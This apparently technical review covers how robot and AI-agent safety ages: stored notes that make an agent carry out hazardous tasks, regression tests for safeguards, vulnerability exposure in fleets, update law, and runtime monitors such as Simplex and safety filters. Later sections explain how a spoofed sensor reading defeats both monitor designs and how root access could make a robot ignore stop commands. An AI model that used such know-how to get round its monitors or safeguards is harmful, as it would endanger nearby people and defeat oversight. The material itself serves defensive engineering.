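The researchers also added 50 hazardous tasks to the agent's experience. Notes on carrying out these tasks made the agent less safe. Notes on refusing them gave the lowest attack success rates, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. A mixture of both kinds gave results in between. The researchers chose by hand which notes entered the memory, whereas a deployed robot would first have to recognise that a task was hazardous, which is the ability in question.

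A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to find out whether anything has become worse. For learned safeguards, engineers would give the old and new versions the same hazardous instructions and compare the results one by one. If b instructions change from safe to unsafe and c change from unsafe to safe, a standard test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value above about 2 is hard to attribute to chance. GPT-4o's results show why the individual changes matter. Its total rose by 18 tasks, but the percentages in the study's analysis of causes imply about 34 changes from safe to unsafe. If those were all from the same run, about 16 tasks must have changed the other way, which gives z = 18/√50, or 2.5. An engineer who looked only at the total would miss nearly half of the new failures. Some changes will be random, so each instruction needs several runs.

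Frequent tests are feasible mainly in simulation. Testing 269 instructions at the start and every 20 steps takes about 3,800 runs, or roughly 125 hours on a physical arm at two minutes per run. But with a check only every 50 rounds, the collapse at round 60 would have gone unnoticed until round 100. The tests should use the robot's actual notes and a long context, because a fresh copy of the model has neither. They should also include harmless tasks, because otherwise an update that makes the robot refuse everything would pass.

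Staged release is a poor way to detect that an update has weakened a safeguard. Suppose each robot receives one hazardous request a month, and an update raises the share it carries out from 2% to 5%. A first group of 20 robots would receive about five such requests in a week and would have a 77% chance of handling them all safely. The regression test has to come before the small release, which can then check for problems the laboratory missed.

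Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback policy, but they report no robot trials of one. Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, can fail in two ways. Restoring the old weights would not have helped the household agent, because its weights never changed, so a backup has to include the stored notes. An old version may also no longer suit the robot. In the rusting pendulum, a rollback would have restored the frozen copies, which failed. Operators should therefore test the fallback on the robot in its current condition.

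### What a field study would have to measure

There appears to be no long-term field study of learned safeguards in a robot fleet. The evidence comes from simulated agents, text models and short tests of robot policies.

Such a study would need at least two groups of similar robots in the same buildings. One group would keep its original weights and notes, and the other would learn or receive updates as usual. If only the second group became less safe, learning would be the likely cause. If both did, the surroundings or the hardware would be a more likely cause. Every month, researchers would copy each robot's software and notes into a simulator and run the same hazardous and harmless tasks, plus some that the makers had not seen. They would also need to record each robot's wear, the length of its tasks and every change to its software.

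Detecting a weakened safeguard by counting accidents alone would require a very large fleet. If robots commit one unsafe act per 100 robot-months, a fleet of 1,000 would commit ten a month, and a 50% increase to 15 would be only 1.6 standard deviations above normal. Over six months, the same increase would produce 90 unsafe acts instead of 60, a difference of 3.9 standard deviations. In a six-month trial with 50 robots, the expected number would be 3 without any decline and 4.5 with it, which is far too few to tell the difference. Researchers would also need to know how many hazardous situations each robot had met, since a weakened safeguard can go unnoticed in a month with few hazards.

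## How protection against attackers ages

A robot will become easier to attack even if its operator keeps its brakes adjusted, its weights frozen and its stored notes unchanged. Its security depends partly on what attackers know and what their tools cost, and both can change.

Most flaws are present from the first day and become dangerous when someone finds them. AI tools have sped up the search. ITPro's *OpenAI and Cisco partner to fight AI bug avalanche* cites an estimate by the security firm CRACI that the discovery rate of CVEs (publicly numbered flaws) has risen by more than 130% since 2025. It also cites warnings that patches are not keeping pace. Once someone publishes a working attack, the next attacker needs less skill and money. A leaked key works for attackers until the maker replaces it on every robot that accepts it.

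Encryption can weaken too. In early December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that the biggest US technology firms were urging everyone to adopt stronger encryption because AI laboratories had found new weaknesses. A robot whose encryption method is built into a chip may need new hardware to follow that advice.

Components also lose support. The maintainers of ROS 1 stopped issuing fixes for its last version, Noetic, on 31 May 2025. A delivery robot built on Noetic in 2021 and used for 12 years would run for its last eight years on middleware that the original maintainers no longer fix.

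### The exposure period

A robot's exposure period runs from the day a flaw becomes public to the day the owner installs a fix. Its length depends on how quickly the maker writes the fix and the owner installs it. Adding up these periods across a fleet gives the fleet's exposure in robot-days.

Suppose a flaw affects 1,000 robots and the maker takes 60 days to release a fix. That is 60,000 robot-days of exposure. Suppose that half of the unrepaired robots then update every 30 days. The number still exposed t days after the release is

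U(t) = 1,000 × 2^(−t/30)

Over time, this adds up to 1,000 × 30 / ln 2, or about 43,000 robot-days. The total is about 103,000 robot-days, an average of 103 days per robot. Three months after the release, 125 robots are still exposed.

Owners who never update make this much worse. If they own 100 of the 1,000 robots, those 100 add 36,500 robot-days of exposure in the first year after the release, nearly as many as the other 900 combined. They add the same number every year until someone retires or repairs them.

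The days after a release can also be more dangerous than the days before it, because attackers can compare the old and new software to see what the maker fixed. If the daily chance of an attack on each exposed robot is one in 100,000 before the release and five times that afterwards, the expected number of attacks on the original fleet is 0.6 before the release and 2.2 after it.

Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work beside people, had a flaw of this kind in its PolyScope 5 software. According to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*, anyone who could reach a particular network service on the controller could run commands with full privileges. The company fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1, but each customer has to install the update. The attack works only if the service is on, so an owner who can't update yet can turn the service off. The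 US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no public attacks when the flaw was disclosed.

The exposure period excludes any time when an attacker knows about a flaw but the public does not, so the actual time at risk may be longer.

### What a database of robot flaws can show

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database on 2 December 2026. It lists published flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

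| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
| A robot flaw needs no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| A robot flaw has confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| A robot flaw could have serious physical effects, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only eight of the assessed flaws required someone to touch the hardware. For AI software, the share with a confirmed fix was 90%.

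These figures cover only the flaws that people looked for, found and published. Researchers tend to study robots they can afford, and they can test a network service from a desk. Suppose robots had 100 network flaws and 100 flaws that required physical access, and researchers found and published 40 of the first kind and 10 of the second. Network flaws would then make up 80% of the published list but only half of the total. One thorough study can also shift the figures, as with a window-cleaning robot that had 17 reported flaws.

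The security company VicOne helped build the database, and CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, names VicOne's researchers as the organisers of the community's hacking village. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the programme "vendor-neutral". The company sells robot security, so it benefits if buyers conclude that robots are insecure. That interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to publish the selection rules and let others check the classifications.

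The figure for fixes may miss some fixes that were never recorded. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, an older post on the Open Robotics forum about an earlier project, quotes the CVE list's statement that it does not contain information about fixes. A maker may repair a cloud service without issuing a new software version, or release firmware that nobody outside the company tests, as apparently happened with UniBLEed. Recently published flaws have also had less time to be fixed.

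Record-keeping probably explains part of the gap between robots and AI software. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a repair in the code, whereas robot firmware is usually closed. But robots would reach 90% only if about 103 of the 128 robot flaws without a confirmed fix had already been repaired. That seems unlikely, given cases such as the Vision 60, whose advisory listed no solution. Robot makers therefore do appear to repair fewer flaws, though the difference is probably smaller than the raw gap of 40 percentage points. These figures also don't measure how many owners have installed the fixes.

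### Seven months for LeRobot

LeRobot is Hugging Face's open-source toolkit for training and running robot policies. It lets a robot send observations to a more powerful computer, called a policy server, which runs the model and returns actions. In the affected versions, the server accepts data without checking who sent it and unpacks it in a way that can run commands hidden inside. Anyone who can reach the server over the network could take control of it, and possibly of the connected robots as well.

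| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A researcher reports the flaw |
| January 2026 | The project acknowledges the risk and says the code needs an almost complete rewrite |
| 27 February | The flaw becomes public, according to its CVE record |
| 23 April | The CVE record appears |
| 2 June | A fix is in the project's code but not in a stable release |
| 7 July | Version 0.6.0 comes out |

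The early dates come from The Hacker News (2026) and the June status from Tech Times (2026). The new version came out 130 days after the date in the CVE record and more than six months after the first report, and owners then still had to install it.

Version 0.6.0 probably contains the fix, because VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* said it was planned for that version. The release announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), describes new models, benchmarks and training tools but doesn't mention the flaw. The CVE record, as republished by GCVE (2026), last changed a week after the release. It lists versions up to 0.5.1 as affected, names no fixed version and gives the status of all other versions as "unknown". To be certain, an owner has to inspect or test the code.

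According to the announcement, users who need an older NVIDIA model, GR00T N1.5, should also stay on version 0.5.1, because the new release replaces that model. These users must either retrain or replace a working policy, or keep version 0.5.1, the last version known to have the flaw. A separate release with only the security fix would have spared them this choice.

Incomplete records can also hide a flaw from automatic checks. GitHub's entry for the same flaw, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-F7VJ-73PM-M822* (2026), listed no affected versions in April, and GitHub had not reviewed it. A tool that checked a robot's software against that entry alone would have found no match.

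Steven Palma, who leads the project, said that LeRobot had mainly been a research tool, so secure deployment had not been a strong focus. That reasonably explains the original design, but it is a weaker reason for a long delay after the team had acknowledged the risk. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10772* (2025), an earlier warning, records a missing login in another part of LeRobot and states that the vendor did not respond when contacted.

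The flaw's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 measures how bad an attack would be, not how likely one is. On 30 September, EPSS, a statistical model, estimated the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 1%. A laboratory with its policy server on a closed network can reasonably wait a few weeks to test the new version. A laboratory whose server is open to the internet should disconnect it first.

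### When the repair is also a risk

Operators sometimes have good reasons to delay a security update. Feng and colleagues describe functional safety, the tradition behind the standards IEC 61508 and ISO 10218, as preventing harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. Engineers in this tradition analyse the hazards and decide how reliable each safety function has to be. Their safety evidence applies to a particular version of the robot, and an update creates another.

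A security repair can make a robot fail its stopping test by adding a small delay. The office robot, moving at 1.5 m/s with good brakes, stops in 37.5 cm once the brakes engage. If its software takes 60 milliseconds to react, the robot travels another 9 cm, for a total of 46.5 cm. Suppose a repair stops intruders from sending commands by making the software verify the sender of every command, which adds 30 milliseconds. The total becomes 51 cm, and the robot fails the test because its limit is 50 cm.

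IEC 61508 therefore asks engineers to analyse what a change affects and then repeat the relevant tests. In the fleet of 1,000 robots, 45 days of retesting would add 45,000 robot-days of exposure. Installing the update immediately is better only if

N × T × h × s > q × D

where N is the number of robots, T the days of retesting, h the daily chance of an attack on each robot, s the share of attacks that injure someone, q the chance that the untested update has a dangerous defect, and D the number of injuries the defect would cause.

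If the daily chance of an attack is one in 100,000 and one attack in ten injures someone, waiting to install an update leads to an expected 0.045 injuries. If the update is untested and has a 1% chance of a defect that injures 20 people before anyone finds it, installing it immediately leads to an expected 0.2 injuries, so the operator should wait. If someone then publishes an easy tool that makes attacks ten times as frequent, this raises the expected injuries from waiting to 0.45, and the operator should update. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but a published tool can reverse the decision even if the robot and the update stay the same.

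Stopping the robots avoids both risks, but only while the owner can do without the robots. Blocking the vulnerable service or disconnecting the robots from the network may be enough and costs less.

Another option is a temporary shield, which blocks attempts to use a flaw without repairing it. ITPro describes Shirudo, an open-source project from Cisco and OpenAI in which AI agents write these shields as small programs. The programs run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents test each shield before applying it, and each shield has a cryptographic signature. The companies report that Shirudo blocked attacks on two recent flaws, neither specific to robots.

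A shield would give an operator time to test the permanent repair, but it runs on the robot's computer and could change its timing. Shirudo depends on eBPF, a Linux kernel feature whose verifier checks that eBPF programs are safe to run. Anthropic's models found more than one hundred flaws in this verifier. Maintainers are repairing them, but a robot with an old kernel may still have them. Shields are therefore more promising for the computer that handles a robot's cloud connection than for the one that controls its brakes.

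The best long-term remedy is to keep those two computers separate. If a repair cannot affect the brake controller, engineers don't have to repeat the whole braking assessment. Makers have to plan this separation before the first sale, because an update can hardly split one computer into two.

### After support ends

After a maker stops issuing repairs, every new flaw stays open until the owner retires the robot. Suppose researchers publish one serious flaw a year in a robot that stays in service for 12 years, and the maker supports it for the first five. During those five years, each flaw stays open for an average of 103 days, for a total of about 1.4 years of exposure. Of the flaws published in the remaining seven years, the earliest stays open for nearly seven years and the latest for a few months, for a total of about 24.5 years. Most of the exposure comes after support ends, even though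 the robot's software is no worse than before.

Buyers often can't plan for the end of software updates. In 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked at 184 connected products and found that about 89% of the makers' product pages did not state how long updates would last.

### Legal duties and standards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers both reporting and support. Since 11 September 2026, makers of products with digital elements have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines. Makers do not have to report flaws that only researchers have demonstrated.

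Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers must then handle flaws for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The period has to reflect how long people can reasonably expect to use the product, so five years may be too short for an industrial arm. Makers must show buyers the month and year when support ends. They must also provide security fixes separately from new functions where technically feasible, which would help with problems like LeRobot's. The Act largely excludes free software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds a commercial robot with such software must check it and handle its flaws. Road vehicles, medical devices and certified aircraft have their own rules.

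The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January). It requires that control systems not create a dangerous situation even if a malicious third party interferes, according to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*, a Japanese news summary. The regulation's section on protection against corruption also requires a machine to identify the software it needs for safe operation and to collect evidence of changes to that software. An investigator could use this evidence to check whether someone had altered a robot's software before an accident.

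Tech Times expected the EU's AI Act to apply fully in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Standards can turn such general duties into engineering requirements, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 10218:2025 covers security only where it affects safety, while IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, covers it more broadly. The series has separate parts for the maker's development process, the product and the owner's security programme. The development part requires makers to check that a security update fixes the problem without causing new ones, which addresses both sides of the update dilemma.

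US federal law has no general requirement to keep robots updated. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive security practices. Makers of surgical robots and other connected medical devices must give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling security flaws when they apply for approval. California requires reasonable security features in connected devices. The Cyber Trust Mark, a federal label for consumer devices, is voluntary.

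China regulates the reporting of flaws more strictly. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, and to repair them promptly. Researchers generally may not publish details before a fix is available. These rules can shorten the time a flaw is public but unrepaired, but they also mean the state learns of flaws before they are repaired, and critics worry that state hackers could use them. VicOne also lists GB/T 45502-2025, a recommended but not compulsory standard that sets a security baseline for service robots.

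### Robots already sold

| Rule | Effect on robots already sold |
|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The reporting duty applies; the other duties apply to robots sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Robots that met the earlier rules can stay in use; a substantial modification can bring new duties |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Written for new robots and installations; no general duty to upgrade |
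| IEC 62443 | Owners of unsupported systems can use other protections where no patches exist |
| US rules | The FTC can act on past deception; the medical-device duty covers applications since 29 March 2023 |
| Chinese rules | Makers must report and repair flaws in existing products, and maintain security for the legal or agreed period |

A robot sold in Europe in November 2027 could work until 2039 without the Act ever requiring its maker to repair a security flaw. If attackers began to exploit a flaw, the maker would have to report it and tell affected users what they could do, but the advice might be to disconnect the robot. The full duties apply to units sold after the deadline, even if the model is old.

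The definition of "substantial modification" also affects who will repair an abandoned robot. A security repair does not normally count as a substantial modification if it leaves the robot's purpose unchanged and adds no new risk. But a repair company that replaces the control software and introduces a new hazard may take on the duties of a manufacturer, which could discourage it from doing the repair.

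Until the newer rules cover most robots in use, buyers have to get support through the contract. The contract should state the date support ends, how quickly the maker will fix serious flaws, and whether security fixes will be delivered separately from other changes. If a robot will outlast its support, the buyer also needs to know before buying whether it can do its job without a network connection.

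## Limiting harm when an attack goes unnoticed

If an intruder controls the office robot's main computer for a week without setting off an alarm, any protection that is triggered by an alarm does nothing in that time. Huisman and colleagues call such protections active and point out that they may not help against an undetected attacker. Passive protections, such as limits on the signals that reach the motors, work all the time. One way to compare them is by the reachable set, which contains every state an undetected attacker could bring about.

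For a wheeled robot on an open floor, this set is roughly a circle. In 20 seconds an intruder could drive the office robot up to 30 m away at 1.5 m/s, but only 10 m at 0.5 m/s.

### Limits that the main computer cannot change

A speed limit built into the hardware is much harder for an intruder to remove than one set in software. At a fixed battery voltage, an electric motor has a top speed, and the gears determine how fast the wheels turn at that speed. If the office robot weighs 50 kg, gears that cut its top speed from 1.5 m/s to 0.5 m/s also cut its kinetic energy from 56 joules to 6. But the same gears triple how hard the wheels can push, so the robot could pin someone against a wall with more force. A clutch that slips above a set force would prevent this, though the robot might then fail to climb a ramp with a full load.

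A separate safety controller is a small computer with a short program and few inputs, such as a contact switch in the bumper. It can slow or stop the motors whatever the main computer commands. The main computer should be able to lower the controller's speed limit but not raise it. An intruder on the main computer could then stop the robot but could not make it exceed the limit.

Restricted permissions reduce the damage an intruder can do inside the main computer. The speech recognition program has to send the planner a destination but never has to set a wheel speed. The ROS 2 middleware can restrict each program to particular topics, although developers have to switch this on. With these restrictions in place, someone who takes over the speech program can send the robot to the wrong room, but the planner still steers around people on the way. An intruder with root access can change the permissions,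 so the safety controller needs its own hardware.

Network isolation limits which parts of a robot an attacker can reach from another system. The wiring that carries motor commands should have no route to the office Wi-Fi except through a gateway that passes only a few kinds of message, such as destinations and battery levels. This mostly inconveniences technicians, who may have to plug in a cable to diagnose a motor.

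### How the Simplex design works

A hardware limit is the same everywhere, so a robot limited to 0.5 m/s crosses an empty hall as slowly as a crowded one. Runtime assurance is more flexible. It is a separate, simpler mechanism that checks or overrides a complex controller while the robot operates. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed one such design, Simplex, for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating controllers while a machine was running. It works in five steps:

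1. The complex controller, which may be a learned model, proposes a command.
2. A simple monitor predicts where the robot would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. The monitor checks whether a trusted controller could still bring the robot back to safety from there.
4. If so, the command goes to the motors. If not, the trusted controller takes over.
5. When the robot is well inside the safe region again, the complex controller gets control back.

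The trusted controller doesn't need to be able to do the robot's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes as fundamental to Simplex. For some robots, a controller that can only brake is enough, and engineers can analyse it far more thoroughly than a VLA.

The monitor also responds the same way whether a dangerous command comes from a planning error, a backdoor or an intruder, so Simplex can limit the harm from a backdoor that no feasible test would find. But the monitor protects only the property it checks, so one that keeps a delivery robot on the pavement won't stop it from taking a parcel to the wrong house.

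Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested Simplex on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The monitor relies on the trusted controller's region of attraction, the set of positions and headings from which that controller is certain to recover. The researchers calculated this region in advance, which took about 100 minutes for each version of the controller. On the robot, each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within the 50 milliseconds available.

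In an idealised simulation, predicting one step ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. The researchers then injected steering faults into the physical robot as it drove in circles. The totals across all the versions they tested were:

| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Takeovers | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
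| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The one-step prediction failed on the real robot because its model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. The longest prediction had no violations in 70 takeovers, but the true violation rate could still be about 4%. All three violations with the half-second prediction came from a version that switched between two trusted controllers to recover faster, which is a reason to keep the trusted part simple.

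The trusted controllers interfered little in three further runs on an urban track, where the complex controller was a neural network that had learned from a human driver. Excluding the start and end of the course, they took over three times in total, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path.

These tests involved faults rather than attacks. The monitor can't distinguish a reversed steering command caused by a fault from one caused by an attacker, so the results should also apply to an intruder who controls only the complex controller, but not to one who can switch off the monitor, which is possible if the monitor and the complex controller run on the same computer.

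### A safety margin that may not shrink too fast

Simplex hands over control completely. A safety filter instead changes the proposed command as little as possible. Engineers often build one from a control barrier function, written h(x), which measures the safety margin when the robot is in state x. The margin is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands for which

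dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, so it never drops below zero.

Suppose the office robot is driving straight at a wall and has to stay 0.5 m away. If d is its distance from the wall, the margin is h = d − 0.5. Driving at speed v reduces the margin by v metres every second, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

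With α = 1 per second, the filter allows the full 1.5 m/s until the robot is 2 m from the wall. It allows 0.5 m/s at 1 m and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m. The robot never has to brake harder than 1.5 m/s², which even its worn brakes could deliver. With α = 2, it could keep its full speed until 1.25 m from the wall, but it would then need the full 3 m/s² of new brakes.

Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex partly because a filter can switch on and off rapidly near the limit, which wears out the motors. For some robots, calculating the smallest change that makes a command safe can also take an unpredictable amount of time.

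Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, added such a filter to the VLA π0.5 without retraining it. The filter keeps the whole arm, and anything it is holding, away from occupied parts of a three-dimensional map. In 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles near the task, the share of runs without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%. Task completion also rose, from 49.1% to 55.5%, because collisions had been ending some runs early. On tasks that varied the object to pick up, however, completion fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. With an older filter that protected only the gripper, the robot completed 68.1% of all tasks but collided in 27% of runs, about three times as often as with the new filter.

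In a demonstration on a physical Franka FR3 arm, the filter worked while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, and the arm still put a banana in a bowl twice. The demonstration did not include a success rate. None of these tests involved an attacker, and the filter can't protect against an obstacle that no sensor has detected. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) likewise finds that filters given exact object positions do better than filters that work from camera images.

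### What one false reading does to both designs

Suppose an attacker makes the office robot's only distance sensor report 1 m too much. If the attacker increases the error by 1 mm with each reading, at ten readings a second, this takes 100 seconds. The filter then enforces v ≤ α(d + 1 − 0.5), which with α = 1 lets the robot hit the wall at 0.5 m/s, even though the filter calculated that every command was safe.

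Simplex does worse in this example. If the trusted controller brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 0.375 m to stop from full speed, so the monitor hands over control at a measured distance of 0.875 m. The true distance would then be minus 12.5 cm, so the robot hits the wall at 1.5 m/s, with nine times as much energy, before the trusted controller takes over. An earlier handover wouldn't solve the problem if the trusted controller also used the false reading to decide where to stop. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) identifies this dependence on misleading measurements as the reason safety is hard to guarantee under a sensor attack.

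Engineers could subtract the largest possible error from every distance reading, but if that error is 1 m, the robot has to stay 1.5 m from everything and can't get through a doorway. A second, independent distance sensor is a better solution. If the attacker can falsify only one of the two, a filter that always uses the lower reading is safe, and nobody has to work out which sensor is wrong. An attacker can still stop the robot by lowering one reading.

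*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) applies a more general version of this idea to a drone. The filter uses recent readings and commands to work out every state the drone could be in if one measurement were false. It then changes the original command as little as needed to make it safe in all of those states.

In tests with simulated attackers, a Holybro X500 drone had to stay inside a 6 m square. With an ordinary barrier-function filter, the drone left the square when an attack replaced a position reading with a constant, scaled it down or shifted it by 1.5 m, but not under random noise. The new filter kept the drone inside under all four attacks, and the drone could continue its route, although it flew more cautiously on one side after the shift.

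The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary filter can fail under attack, but weaker evidence that the remedy works. The drone's second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, whereas two real sensors would disagree slightly. The attack was also a program on the drone's own computer, not a false signal sent to a sensor. The guarantee holds only when some command is safe for every possible state. If no such command exists, the drone receives a command to stay where it is.

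### When stopping is dangerous

Factory safety rules mostly assume that a machine without power is harmless, but a humanoid that loses power mid-step falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

Researchers at Siemens built a work area for a Unitree G1 robot with light beams across its open side. When someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency button, a certified safety controller outside the robot sends it a wireless stop command. The robot stops walking but keeps its balance, and it stays still until a person resets the system. It also stops if the connection fails. Established methods can rate the reliability of each step up to the stop command, but not the robot's response, because that response depends on balancing software on an ordinary computer.

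An attacker with root access, which Laflamme gained on this model of robot, could probably exploit the same weak point by making the robot ignore the stop command. The work area has no relay to cut the robot's power instead. Adding one as a last resort would make sense if the operator used it only when nobody was close enough for the robot to fall on them.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 humanoid robot to choose between stopping upright and making a controlled fall. In simulation, the upright stop worked in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts that started from recorded human movements, but it became unreliable at about 2–3 m/s. The decision rule approved 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78% of the stops it approved worked. If these rates describe the same attempts, the rule also rejected about a third of the stops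 that would have worked, so the robot would often fall unnecessarily.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) argues that a humanoid should always stay in a state from which it can stop safely. Keeping it below 2 m/s near people would be a simple step towards that.

Other robots need different fallbacks:

| Robot | Danger of cutting the power | Safer fallback | What the fallback needs |
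|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled delivery robot | It may roll down a ramp | Brakes that close by spring force when the power fails | Brakes in good condition |
| Walking robot | It falls | Stand still, then sit down | Power and working balance software |
| Drone | It drops | Land in a clear place | A battery reserve and a correct height reading |
| Care robot lifting a patient | The patient may fall | Hold the patient, then lower them slowly | A mechanical brake and a way to lower the arm by hand |
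| Surgical robot | An instrument may move, or keep its grip on tissue | Hold still, then let staff release and withdraw the instruments | Trained staff and a manual release |

A fallback is reliable only if it doesn't depend on anything the attacker controls. The drone in Tan's experiment hovers when no command is safe, but it needs a correct velocity estimate to hover, and it still has to land before its battery runs out.

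### Recovery and manual control

Feng and colleagues treat recoverability as a separate safety property because a robot can rarely undo a physical action. They propose injecting faults and measuring how often and how quickly the fallback routines succeed.

A fallback makes the robot safe for the moment but leaves the intruder in its system. Removing the intruder requires a trusted copy of the robot's software, kept in storage that the main computer can read but not change. After the engineers have saved any evidence, a small start-up program checks the copy's signature and reinstalls the software from it. The reinstalled software still has its original flaws, and stolen passwords still work, so the operator has to block the route the intruder used and replace the passwords before reconnecting the robot.

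Reinstalling the software on a schedule helps even if nobody has noticed an attack. If the office robot restores its software every night while charging, an intruder has to break in again after at most a day. The robot also loses the maps and notes it made that day. Keeping them would be convenient, but an intruder could leave harmful changes in them.

People also need a way to take over that doesn't pass through the compromised computer. An app may not be enough, since an attacker might lock the operator out of it, as on the Vision 60. A handheld remote could communicate directly with the safety controller. A lever that disengages the wheels would let two people push the robot out of the way, but would also make it easier to steal. People need several seconds to understand what is happening, and the fallback has to keep everyone safe until then.

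### Conflicts over telemetry, updates and stopping

Some protections make others weaker. A design choice can ease each conflict, but at a cost:

| Conflict | Design choice | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry helps reveal attacks but exposes private data | The robot sends a daily summary of its residuals and alarms, and the owner releases detailed records only for an investigation | An attack that leaves the summary normal may never lead to an investigation |
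| Updates repair flaws but give attackers a way in | The robot requires signatures from both the maker and the operator, and no remote update can change the safety controller | Urgent repairs take longer, and the safety controller needs a technician's visit |
| An emergency stop that is easy to reach protects people but invites abuse | Anyone can press the button on the robot, but a remote stop needs a login and affects only one zone | Staff have to send several messages in an emergency that affects the whole building |

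Feng and colleagues' model places telemetry and updates at the same boundary between the robot and the cloud, so a break-in there can affect both. A one-way link would separate them, because it sends telemetry out but has no hardware for receiving anything. An intruder at the maker's server couldn't use the link to send commands, but the maker couldn't use it for remote repairs either.

Requiring both the maker and the operator to sign each update is worthwhile only if their keys are separate. If an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing both is 0.01%. But an operator who signs every update without checking it adds little protection against a malicious update that the maker has already signed. Checking also delays fixes. If it takes two days, a fleet of 1,000 robots has 2,000 more robot-days of exposure to each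 flaw.

If a hospital divides its 200 delivery robots into ten zones, each with its own remote stop, one malicious stop could ruin 20 deliveries instead of 200. But in a fire, someone would have to send ten messages to stop them all. The effect of a stop should also depend on what the robot is doing. If it is lifting a patient, the arm should hold still and then lower the patient slowly.
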